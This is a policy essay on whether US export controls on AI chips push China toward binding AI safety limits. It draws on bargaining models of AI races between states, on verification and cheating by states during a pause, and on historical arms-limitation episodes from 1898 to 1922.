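# AI export controls and international AI safety cooperation: can they coexist, and do they push a rival to seek safety limits?

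## The restrictions, the cooperation and the two questions

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods, software or services to listed countries or firms, or require a license for it. The United States has used them since October 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, and *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) calls them central to the two countries' technological rivalry. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to a bulletin from China's state news agency (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Less than two months later, the United States issued a rule against Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that the rule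 was issued on the day President Donald Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

This raises two questions. Does a country that expects to fall behind in AI come to want binding safety limits because they would also slow the country ahead? And can restrictions and safety agreements coexist, or does one wreck the other? The answers could differ, since two governments might keep an incident hotline open for years without the restrictions making either of them want a limit on AI.

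### Why chips are the point of control

A developer needs three technical inputs to make an AI model: data, algorithms and compute, which is the computing power used to train and run the model. More compute has predictably improved general performance. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist. A project at the frontier (at or near the highest capability yet reached) takes tens to hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

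*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, such as data and algorithms. Outsiders can detect large-scale training, since it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them from a particular buyer, whereas anyone who holds a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can make another. Officials can count chips and measure what they can do. Very few firms can produce them.

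Epoch AI's account of how chips are produced illustrates that last point. Nvidia, an American company, designs about half of the AI chips sold, and its chips supply over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design their own. Most designers send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC combines the processor with high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive and comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the factories need to etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. So a government with influence over a few firms in a few friendly countries can largely decide who gets compute. Huawei has to use a separate manufacturing chain because American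 controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

Smuggling weakens the barrier, though. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, a unit based on Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that countries could eventually build their own chip industries, which would remove the control that a concentrated supply chain now offers, and that dangerous AI work may need less compute over time. Tighter US controls also give China more reason to build a supply chain that avoids them. Sastry and colleagues list evasion and "decoupling" among the risks of governing through compute.

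### What the United States restricts, and why

There are five main kinds of restriction, and the reasons for them differ somewhat.

- Chips. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The security case is partly military: Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, warns that relaxing the controls may give up long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. The economic case rests on past experience. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from a conservative think tank, describes 25 years in which the United States lost one industry after another to China, and recommends a ban so that AI does not follow.
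- Chipmaking equipment. These controls cover EUV machines and other tools, and related ones cover components such as high-bandwidth memory. They are meant to keep China from making for itself what it cannot buy. Alan Estevez, who ran the controls under President Biden, told an audience in remarks published by the law firm Covington (2026) that China was "a couple of generations behind" the cutting edge and that the equipment controls impaired its ability to catch up. American Compass wants a ban here too, on the same economic grounds.
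- Remote access, which means renting restricted chips in data centres abroad instead of buying them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the November 2026 rule. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The official reason, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop buyers getting round the ban on shipments, while still promoting American technology for legitimate commercial use. ("Super intelligence" is simply the American government's current term for AI. The White House said that Trump and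 Xi had agreed on it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).)
- Model access. Here companies act as well as governments. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, each restrict the use of their models in China and speak of a national security need to protect the American lead, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports. Washington has also accused China of extracting capabilities from American systems. That is a commercial worry too, since cheaper Chinese models have been winning customers among American companies.
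- Blacklisted firms. The Commerce Department keeps an "Entity List" of companies that American suppliers may not sell to without a licence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a long critique of the controls, describes how Washington extended the list across the whole Chinese semiconductor supply chain. Officials justify this largely by the links between China's civilian and military sectors. The essay disputes that, arguing that the companies building China's best models have few or no military ties, and it puts the cost to the global chip industry in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

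Economic reasons can also favour selling. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for that market. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains that the aim was to keep China dependent on American technology, but doubts that this will work while Beijing is pushing for self-reliance. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a middle course, in which the United States sells chips pegged to the performance of China's own and aims for a fixed compute advantage instead of the largest possible one. These different aims matter to the first question because a policy that keeps China supplied but a steady distance behind is much less likely to convince Beijing that it has lost than one that tries to widen the gap every year.

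### What safety cooperation covers

People in both countries repeatedly raise three dangers: loss of control of AI systems, AI-enabled cyberattacks, and AI help with biological weapons. At a 2023 summit in Britain, both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm. Before the two presidents met in Beijing in 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponisation and runaway AI as the risks they needed to discuss, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation with a veteran of unofficial talks between the two countries, also describes cyber and biological risks as shared concerns.

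Rivals have reason to share these worries. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, observe that as the two countries advance the technology, it becomes easier for others to copy, including someone who wants to design a pathogen. An outbreak would spread beyond the country that trained the model.

It is harder to tell how deep the agreement goes. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But the overlap it stresses is on concerns such as transparency to users and system reliability, which are quite different from runaway AI, and the documents were collected in April 2024.

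Forms of cooperation on these risks differ in how much they require of governments. Talks and shared research require the least. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests starting with a way to define urgent safety concerns. An incident hotline requires a bit more, since each side has to admit when something has gone wrong. Pledges about conduct go further, and binding limits on how capable AI systems may be or how fast they may improve require the most. Binding limits need verification, so that each party can check that the other is keeping the agreement. Brundage and Werner expect verification to work mainly by tracking the use of compute, so inspectors would probably have to count the same kinds of chips that Washington withholds from China.

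### How restrictions might create demand for limits

The incentive argument runs like this:

1. Restrictions reduce the compute a rival can get, and so lower its hope of winning the race.
2. A rival that expects to lose will prefer a rule that binds both sides to a race that only the leader can win.
3. So restrictions can create demand for limits. Lifting them before any agreement would remove the rival's reason to sign.

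A Cairo Review essay attacks an early version of this argument, quoting supporters of the controls who hoped to isolate adversaries until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world".

Every step could fail. China may not believe it is losing, or it may believe so and still prefer to build its own chips or retaliate. Liu and Lee record that China answered the American controls with export curbs on critical minerals, and China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* puts China's share of the world's rare earth supply at roughly 70%. The leading country also has to agree, and it may not want to give up a lead it has just spent years widening.

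Even if all of that goes well, step 2 depends on the kind of limit offered. Suppose we could score AI capability on a single scale, with the best American system at 100 and the best Chinese one at 80.

A level cap limits how capable any AI system may be. If the cap is 110, American developers can add 10 points and Chinese developers 30, after which they are equal. The nearest practical example is a "compute cap", a limit on the computing power anyone may use for one system. Sastry and colleagues discuss enforcing one through physical limits on how chips connect. A compute cap would first constrain the country with the most chips. It limits capability only roughly, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

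Under a frozen ranking, both sides slow down or stop where they stand. If their scores are 100 and 80 and each may add 5 points a year, they reach 105 and 85 after one year, and the gap is still 20. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed "pacing", which means developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he presents it as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

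Process rules require steps such as testing, reporting incidents or keeping a human involved in decisions. They don't limit AI capability directly, though they may delay its development. In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't require either country to give up any AI capability.

The incentive argument works best for a level cap, which gives the country behind something it could not win by racing. It looks weak for a frozen ranking. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, assume that Beijing will refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", their word for deliberately slowing a rival's AI progress, to get a mutual deal. A country might accept process rules whether it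 was ahead or behind, so China's agreement to them would be poor evidence that chip controls had created any demand for limits. Real proposals also mix the types. Amodei's November outline for American legislation combines risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with speed limits, and a rival offered a similar package could accept everything except the speed limits.

### The claim that restrictions poison cooperation

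Critics of the controls think they make China less likely to seek safety limits. The Cairo Review argues that American policy has blocked an international safety regime and will continue to, because no set of rules can work worldwide without China, and China will not join a regime whose sponsors are trying to hold it back. The essay also warns of war, since Beijing might move against Taiwan if it came to believe that American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough with chips from there. "Blocked" now looks too strong, given the dialogue and incident channel of September 2026. But those are undemanding kinds of cooperation, and the critics could still be right about binding limits.

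Chinese reactions to Amodei's first essay give the claim some support. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, cited Chinese experts who saw containing China as the shared aim of the American camps for and against a slowdown. State media are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese leaders privately believe, and the line was not uniform even that week. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, according to ABC News.

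The distrust is mutual. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, supports targeted talks under maximum pressure but rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments as low. Brundage and Werner are more hopeful. They think the controls have slowed China's efforts to catch up but will not stop it from eventually having very powerful AI, and they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms agreements and set up hotlines while competing hard in the same technology. Their hope depends on Washington reassuring Beijing that it does not mean to undermine the Communist Party's hold on power.

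The two positions in this dispute imply different behavior by China. If restrictions create demand for limits, we should expect Chinese officials to push for caps that apply equally to both countries, and to push harder as the chip gap widens. If restrictions mainly make safety look like containment, we should expect them to reject limits on capability just when the controls begin to constrain China, though they might still accept a hotline, which would not slow them in the race.

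## When a weaker rival gains from a limit: the bargaining models

A country that is behind in AI gains from a limit if the limit leaves it better off than the race would, which depends on its chance of winning, how dangerous the race is, and what it gets out of the deal. The country ahead makes the same comparison, and a deal needs both to agree. The incentive argument for export controls is mainly about the country behind, so it can easily leave out how the controls affect the leader's willingness to sign.

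### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 100 to either country, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe that hits both is worth −100 to each. Racing carries a 10% risk of that catastrophe. A deal to limit AI removes the risk and divides the 100, giving the laggard a share *s* and the leader the rest. Each country's share includes everything it gets from the deal, such as security, markets and permission to develop its own AI up to some level. Let *p* be the laggard's chance of winning if no catastrophe happens.

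The race is worth 90% of 100*p* to the laggard, minus 10 for the risk of catastrophe, so the laggard accepts a deal if its share, *s*, is more than 90*p* − 10. The leader wins with probability 1 − *p*, so the race is worth 80 − 90*p* to it. A deal gives the leader 100 − *s*, so it accepts if *s* is less than 90*p* + 20.

| Laggard's chance of winning | Least the laggard accepts | Most the leader will give it |
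|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 65 |
| 35% | 21.5 | 51.5 |
| 20% | 8 | 38 |

The range of deals both sides would accept is 30 points wide in every row. Restrictions that lower *p* shift this range in the leader's favor without widening it. If chip controls cut the laggard's chance from 50% to 20%, the laggard will accept a share of 25, which it would have refused before, but the leader will no longer accept an even split.

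This affects which type of limit the two countries could agree on. A level cap comes close to an even split, while a frozen ranking might be worth only 25 to the laggard. At 50% they could agree only on the cap, at 35% on either, and at 20% only on the freeze. So controls that work very well could make the laggard want a cap that the leader no longer has reason to offer.

The room for a deal widens when both governments believe the danger is greater. The 30 points are the expected damage that the deal avoids, from a 10% chance of destroying a prize of 100 and doing another 200 in damage to the two countries combined. If both governments believed the risk was 20%, the room would be 60 points wide, and even a leader with an 80% chance of winning would accept an even split. Evidence that frightens both sides could therefore widen the room for a deal, which chip controls can't do.

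### Waiting, cheating and misjudging the odds

The example treats *p* as fixed and known, and treats a signed deal as a kept one. None of that is safe to assume.

A laggard that expects its chances to recover has a reason to wait. Suppose its chance of winning is 20% today, but it expects 40% once its own chip factories are running. The race would then be worth 26 to it, so it turns down an offer of 25 that looks generous by today's odds. Waiting is risky because the leader might win or the catastrophe might happen in the meantime. Still, controls create demand for a limit only if the laggard thinks its disadvantage will last.

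The leader may also break the deal later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and much of the idea comes from James Fearon's work on why states fight wars when a bargain would have left both better off. If the laggard signs for a share of 25 and winds down its own research, its chance of winning might fall to 5%. The leader would then give it at most 24.5, so the leader does better by walking away from the deal or dictating new terms. The laggard has to accept whatever it is offered, because racing is now worth less than nothing to it. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal at the start, even though 25 is more than it could expect from racing at that point.

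The laggard can cheat too, by using the pause to catch up in secret. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple two-bloc model to compare possible agreements. The most stable agreement gives the first country to defect the smallest increase in its chance of winning. Agreements are also more stable when they reduce the risk of catastrophe more, because a country that defects loses that protection.

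Finally, nobody knows *p*. If the laggard puts its chance at 50%, it asks for at least 35. If the leader puts the laggard's chance at 10%, it offers at most 29, and they fail to agree, even though any shared estimate of *p* would have left room for a deal. Controls might reduce a country's real chances without reducing its own estimate of them, and it bargains on that estimate. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also describe earlier models of the race in which a country that overrates its rival puts too much into capability and so raises the risk, while one that learns it is far behind may give up the prize.

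### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

In *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a deal that would hold despite the commitment problem. In their model, two states do AI research over many periods. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery, and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Ordinary discoveries bring an immediate benefit, which is larger for a state that has them to itself. After some unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches "transformative AI", which brings it a lasting benefit and does lasting harm to the other.

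In the modeled deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap constant. If either state breaks the terms, both return permanently to the non-cooperative outcome, which usually means racing. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and the leader is guaranteed to come first. Accidents also become rarer, since only one state is experimenting.

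Whether both sides will accept a limit depends on the gap between them and on how valuable ordinary AI is. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind won't race. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. It is the closest these models come to the hope that export controls will push a rival to seek safety limits. But the laggard may drop out of the race without any agreement.

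If ordinary advances are worth more, the laggard would rather keep researching than stop without getting something in return, however far behind it is. The leader then has to offer it something, and will only do so if it fears being overtaken. In one numerical case, the deal works only at a gap of exactly two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader does. The paper calls this the "Goldilocks" effect. It also requires high stakes. If losing the race is made less harmful in the model, the leader refuses to share at any gap. And if ordinary AI is valuable enough, no gap prevents a race.

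That last condition seems important in practice, since AI is already very valuable commercially. A country that can gain money and military capability from second-best AI has reason to keep developing it even with no hope of coming first.

Sharing technology with the laggard can work where paying it to stop fails, because sharing keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that cheats. Under a cash deal the gap keeps growing, so the laggard's threat to resume the race weakens every year until the leader can stop paying without consequences. The laggard would want to restart its research before then, and the leader would want to stop paying before the laggard restarts. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date, so the deal fails from the first day. Cash deals do hold in some versions of the model, for example when discoveries come slowly. In some settings, sharing works even if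 the leader can't observe the laggard's research at all.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Soviet draft banned the spread of nuclear weapons, but many countries without them objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Several of these countries were thought capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final treaty of 1968 added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some scholars doubt the United States meant this as a trade, but they argue that the promise was essential to winning over the countries that had to give up the option of building nuclear weapons.

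*The IAEA Solution* counts abstaining from export controls as one way of sharing technology, so a government that imposes them is withholding something it could offer in a deal. In the model, controls could make a deal possible by widening the gap between the leader and its rival when it is too small, but they could remove the leader's reason to bargain if the gap is already wide. The model can't be used to determine which case applies to the United States and China, because it measures the gap in abstract discoveries, and there is no agreed way to count those.

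### A laggard may gamble or attack instead

The incentive argument assumes that a country with poor prospects will look for a way out of the race, but such a country might take more risks instead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another 2022 working paper, Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe ask when a state would deploy a dangerous technology before it knows how to make it safe.

Two states compete for a decisive advantage, and each learns more about the technology over time. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, while losing lowers a state's payoff by between 0 and 1, depending on how hostile the states are to each other (their "enmity"). Each state is therefore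 assumed to prefer losing to a disaster. A state that fully masters the technology can deploy it without danger.

Even with that assumption, the laggard gambles when enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of working. If either the enmity or the chance of success is low, it holds off unless it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat, and those far behind give up, but those only somewhat behind may cut a corner because it is their only chance to win.

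This can make a tie safer than a gap. A laggard that gambles deploys technology at the limit of what it understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In one of the paper's numerical cases, each attempt to deploy at the limit of a state's knowledge carries an 11% risk of disaster, compared with 1% for deploying one step below it. But if the laggard would have held back anyway, helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous.

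The worst outcome for chip controls, then, would be a China that is capable, hostile and behind. Controls that leave it almost no chance of winning might calm the race, and so might letting it catch up. The paper urges caution about deliberately widening or narrowing the gap. It favors first trying to reduce the hostility, which never increases the minimum risk of disaster in its main model.

In these models, safety research that makes a technology a little safer can also raise the total risk, because states that were afraid to use the technology then go ahead. In a low-enmity example, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk per attempt is below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one of them is behind. Once the states are deploying anyway, further safety improvements eventually reduce the total risk.

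A laggard could also try to stop the leader by force. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state that can't keep pace may try to disrupt its rival's program, especially if it expects the rival to gain a decisive military advantage. The paper discusses cyberattacks and limited strikes on data centres or chip factories. In the worked example, then, a low *p* lowers the value of racing fairly but need not lower the laggard's demands by as much, because it could try to disrupt the leader's program instead.

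### The case for parity

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that rough equality gives both countries the best reason to stop racing. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched some of the best American ones. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles might sensibly run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

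The worked example doesn't support this by itself. Its countries care only about average results, so the room for a deal is the same at every *p*. Goldstein and Salib rely on risk aversion, meaning a state would give up some expected gain to avoid the chance of ruin. An even race is the most uncertain kind. Leaving catastrophe aside, a 50% chance of winning 100 has a standard deviation of 50, compared with 40 for a 20% chance. Countries that dislike uncertainty would give up more to avoid an even race, so the room for a deal should be wider near parity.

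They also answer the objection that a bigger lead in AI may bring ever bigger rewards. If so, they argue, a country already ahead should race harder, but two countries near a tie gain the least from each extra bit of effort, and each can match the other's effort. I would be less confident of this if a country could pull ahead unseen, because its rival could not then match the investment in time. For that reason, their proposed joint US–China laboratory includes transparency about the most advanced systems.

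Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by another route. They argue that if superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who want to win the race to build it believe, then the race also risks loss of control of the technology, a dangerous concentration of power at home, and war with a rival that fears defeat. So a government that understood these risks would prefer mutual restraint to racing, even if it cared only about its own survival.

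They call the result a trust dilemma. Each side wants to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. Neither side gains by leaving either outcome alone, so to reach the better one, each must be confident that the other will hold back. They think verification could create that confidence. Without it, a state that fears losing control of its own AI system may still build it. In their example, an American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. They conclude that it would build.

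The worked example can show when both sides would keep a deal without checks. Suppose a country that breaks the deal and races alone is certain to win unless there is a catastrophe. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating is worth 80, so neither side would keep to an even split, which gives each 50, without some check. Once the risk passes 25%, cheating is worth less than 50 and both would keep their word. With a split of 25 to 75, however, the laggard is tempted to cheat until the risk reaches 37.5%, because it gives up only 25 by doing so. It may therefore be hard to make a weak rival keep an unequal deal, even if it is easy to get the rival to agree to one.

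In Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the two states are identical. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a capability gap. Each state pauses or races, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. If both pause, the existing gap still determines who is likelier to eventually win safely. In one possible outcome, which they call "Subversion", the leader pauses out of fear of disaster and the laggard races to overtake it, which is the reverse of what we would expect from the incentive argument.

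The paper's formulas make a mutual pause easier to sustain near parity, although its text links near-parity to racing. When the winner takes the whole prize and there is little uncertainty about the technology, two evenly matched states will keep to a mutual pause if both think losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Under the same assumptions, if the leader has an 80% chance of winning, the laggard needs to believe losing control would be about 3.1 times as bad. The laggard's threshold is higher because it gains little from the pause, and its own racing adds danger only if it wins.

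At higher levels of fear, a pause is more likely when one state leads than at parity. Above 3.1, a leader with those 80% odds would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would then pause too. At parity, mutual racing remains a stable outcome until fear reaches almost 9, so the two states still have to trust each other. Parity therefore seems to help most at moderate levels of fear.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two competing firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, capabilities become dangerous when they get ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. In the cooperative strategy they construct, the firm that is behind always races. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The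 firms hold back together only when they are level.

This resembles a level cap that rises as safety improves. The laggard doesn't ask for restraint while it is behind, because it gains from catching up while the leader waits. When risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm would want to leave. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk, racing no longer is. Pacing is also harder if firms can hide their latest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

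### Why equals may find a pause harder to keep

The best objection to the parity argument is that a rival could make progress in secret. A country with a comfortable lead could discover the cheating late and still have time to respond, but a country level with its rival could not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time a leader would have to respond, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates for real countries.

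In the main case, the laggard is six months behind the leader. About 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, so it slows down as it catches up because it has less left to copy. If the leader stops, the laggard needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries' computing power keeps growing during a pause, which makes a later breakout faster. After two years of compliance, the laggard could catch up in under six months, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

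When countries have less time to respond, they have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, after about 19 months monitoring costs more than they are willing to pay, and the agreement is no longer worth keeping. If the laggard has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the pause can't begin at the baseline cost of monitoring. Halving that cost would make the pause possible, so cheap verification matters most between countries that are close in AI development.

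This gives chip controls a role missing from the parity argument. Cutting the laggard's own research speed by a quarter, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, extends the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the spread of ideas from the leader extends it to almost 15 months. Restrictions could give a nervous leader more time to detect cheating, and perhaps make it more willing to pause.

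Chip controls could also make the laggard more likely to cheat. Gan's agreement preserves the share of control that each country would expect from a contested race, so a weaker laggard gets less from honoring the agreement. If the leader's expected share rises from 50% to 55%, the pause remains worthwhile for about 11 months instead of 19. At 60%, it remains worthwhile for only about three months. Gan calculates the effects of the extra warning time and the smaller share separately, so the model doesn't show whether chip controls would make a pause last longer overall.

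## Four times a weaker power faced arms limits, 1898 to 1987

In the models, a weaker rival may ask for a limit, wait, gamble or cheat. Real governments have done several of these at once. The four episodes below help show which kind of limit the weaker power wanted and why the stronger one agreed or refused. We can't use them to estimate how often weakness leads to a deal, because somebody had already proposed a limit in each one, so they leave out every weak power that simply raced.

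### Russia and the quick-firing gun, 1898–99

Field guns in the 1890s jolted backwards when fired, so their crews had to aim again after every shot. France solved this with its 75mm gun of 1897, whose barrel slid back more than a metre and returned while the carriage stayed still. Stevenson (2018), in *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914*, reports that early prototypes fired up to 22 rounds a minute, while the gun they were meant to replace typically fired one round every five minutes. The French worked in secret and delayed deployment until Germany had committed to an inferior gun, the FK 96, at a cost of 140 million marks.

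Neither Russia nor its rival Austria-Hungary had anything comparable. In February 1898 the Russian war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, told Tsar Nicholas II that adopting quick-firing guns would cost Russia 130 million roubles and Austria-Hungary 100 million. Russia was already spending heavily on its navy and on a build-up in East Asia, and was finding it harder to borrow. Kuropatkin proposed that the two empires put off new artillery for ten years and ban field guns that fired more than three rounds a minute. Russia's existing guns fired one round a minute, and he estimated that the FK 96 and a model Russia was developing could each fire six.

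This was almost literally a level cap, but it left out France and Germany, which were ahead. The foreign minister, Mikhail Muraviev, saw that such a pact would weaken both empires against everyone else, and he expected Germany to resist it. He also thought it almost impossible to stop an invention from spreading. Limits on troops and budgets looked easier to monitor, and they might favour Russia, which had a large standing army. So the plan changed from a cap on a new technology to something closer to a frozen ranking on a measure where Russia ranked high.

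The finance minister, Sergei Witte, had another objection. By his own later account, he warned that Austria-Hungary would take the offer to mean either that Russia was nearly bankrupt and should be made to spend more, or that it was saving money for some hostile plan. Any weaker power that asks for a limit runs this risk, because the request is evidence of weakness.

In August 1898 Russia instead invited all the powers to a conference. It followed in January 1899 with a detailed programme, reprinted in *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907* (Scott, 1915). Russia proposed to freeze the size of armies, navies and military budgets for an agreed period, and to ban new firearms and more powerful explosives. The programme did not name quick-firing guns.

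Russia had not consulted France, its ally, and French leaders were alarmed. According to Stevenson, the army chiefs and President Félix Faure feared that Russia would deprive France of the 75mm gun to save itself the cost of a similar one, and that France would lose a chance to retake Alsace-Lorraine. Kuropatkin had to go to Paris to calm them. France revealed the gun to the public on 14 July 1899, while delegates at The Hague were still discussing arms limits.

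Other governments were no keener on the plan. *British peace activism and 'new' diplomacy* (Hucker, 2015) describes how Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed it as a way for Russia to escape costs it could not afford, and promised to go along with "the conference comedy" with a dagger at his side. The British War Office wanted to be sure the talks were not a trick to shrink the Royal Navy so that other powers could combine against it. At the conference, the German military delegate denied that armaments were crushing anyone and asked whether Germany had ever been more prosperous. The Spectator reported that week that the project was understood to be dead. The German speech became notorious, but Stevenson finds that the Austro-Hungarian, British, American and French delegations privately felt the same way.

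The Final Act of the International Peace Conference called restrictions on military spending "extremely desirable" and asked governments to study them. The delegates did agree on conventions about arbitration and the laws of war. They also drew up three narrow declarations against dropping explosives from balloons, using projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, and using bullets that expand in the body.

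Meanwhile, Russia's War Ministry decided in the summer of 1898 to buy quick-firing guns, partly because it wrongly believed that Germany already had them. By the time of the conference, Witte was telling the Germans that Russia could afford to rearm, and Kuropatkin was telling the French that he could not wait any longer. The shortage of money prompted Russia to propose arms limits but was not severe enough to keep it out of the arms race.

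Historians weigh the tsar's motives differently. Hucker says the invitation was inspired by a book by Ivan Bloch, who argued that modern war would bankrupt nations and destroy the social order. Stevenson starts with the cost of artillery and adds that the Foreign Ministry hoped a peaceful reputation would make it easier to expand in East Asia. Witte later said his own aim was to trick Austria-Hungary into delaying its purchase of guns. These accounts are compatible, since several people with different purposes shaped the proposal, but only the motive Hucker describes would have given the other powers much reason to trust it.

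Russia had also misjudged its rival. Austria-Hungary was short of money too, and it had a reasonably modern field gun only after 1909, in small numbers. Kuropatkin's ten-year pause would have prevented very little that Austria-Hungary could have done.

### Japan and the battleship ratio, 1921–22

The Washington Conference is the best case for the incentive argument, because Japan accepted a limit that left it permanently behind. After the First World War the United States and Japan continued the large naval programmes they had begun during it, and Britain had to try to match them. The historian Tadashi Nakatani's encyclopedia entry *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021) describes the plan proposed by the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, in November 1921. The three powers would build no capital ships (the largest battleships) for ten years, scrap those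 under construction, and fix their total capital-ship tonnage in the ratio 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan, better known as 5:5:3.

Counting only ships already at sea, Japan's delegates calculated that Japan had 70.5% of American naval strength and Britain 147%. Japanese planners believed they needed at least 70% to win a war close to home, in the western Pacific. American planners had reached about the same figure, so they wanted Japan held to 60%. Both navies thought the ten-point difference might decide who would win.

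At first Japan asked for more, a ratio "slightly greater than 60 percent" in general tonnage and perhaps something near equality in purely defensive ships. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram Hughes sent in November, repeats a press statement of this position. Hughes told his ambassador to do his utmost to stop Tokyo from insisting on it.

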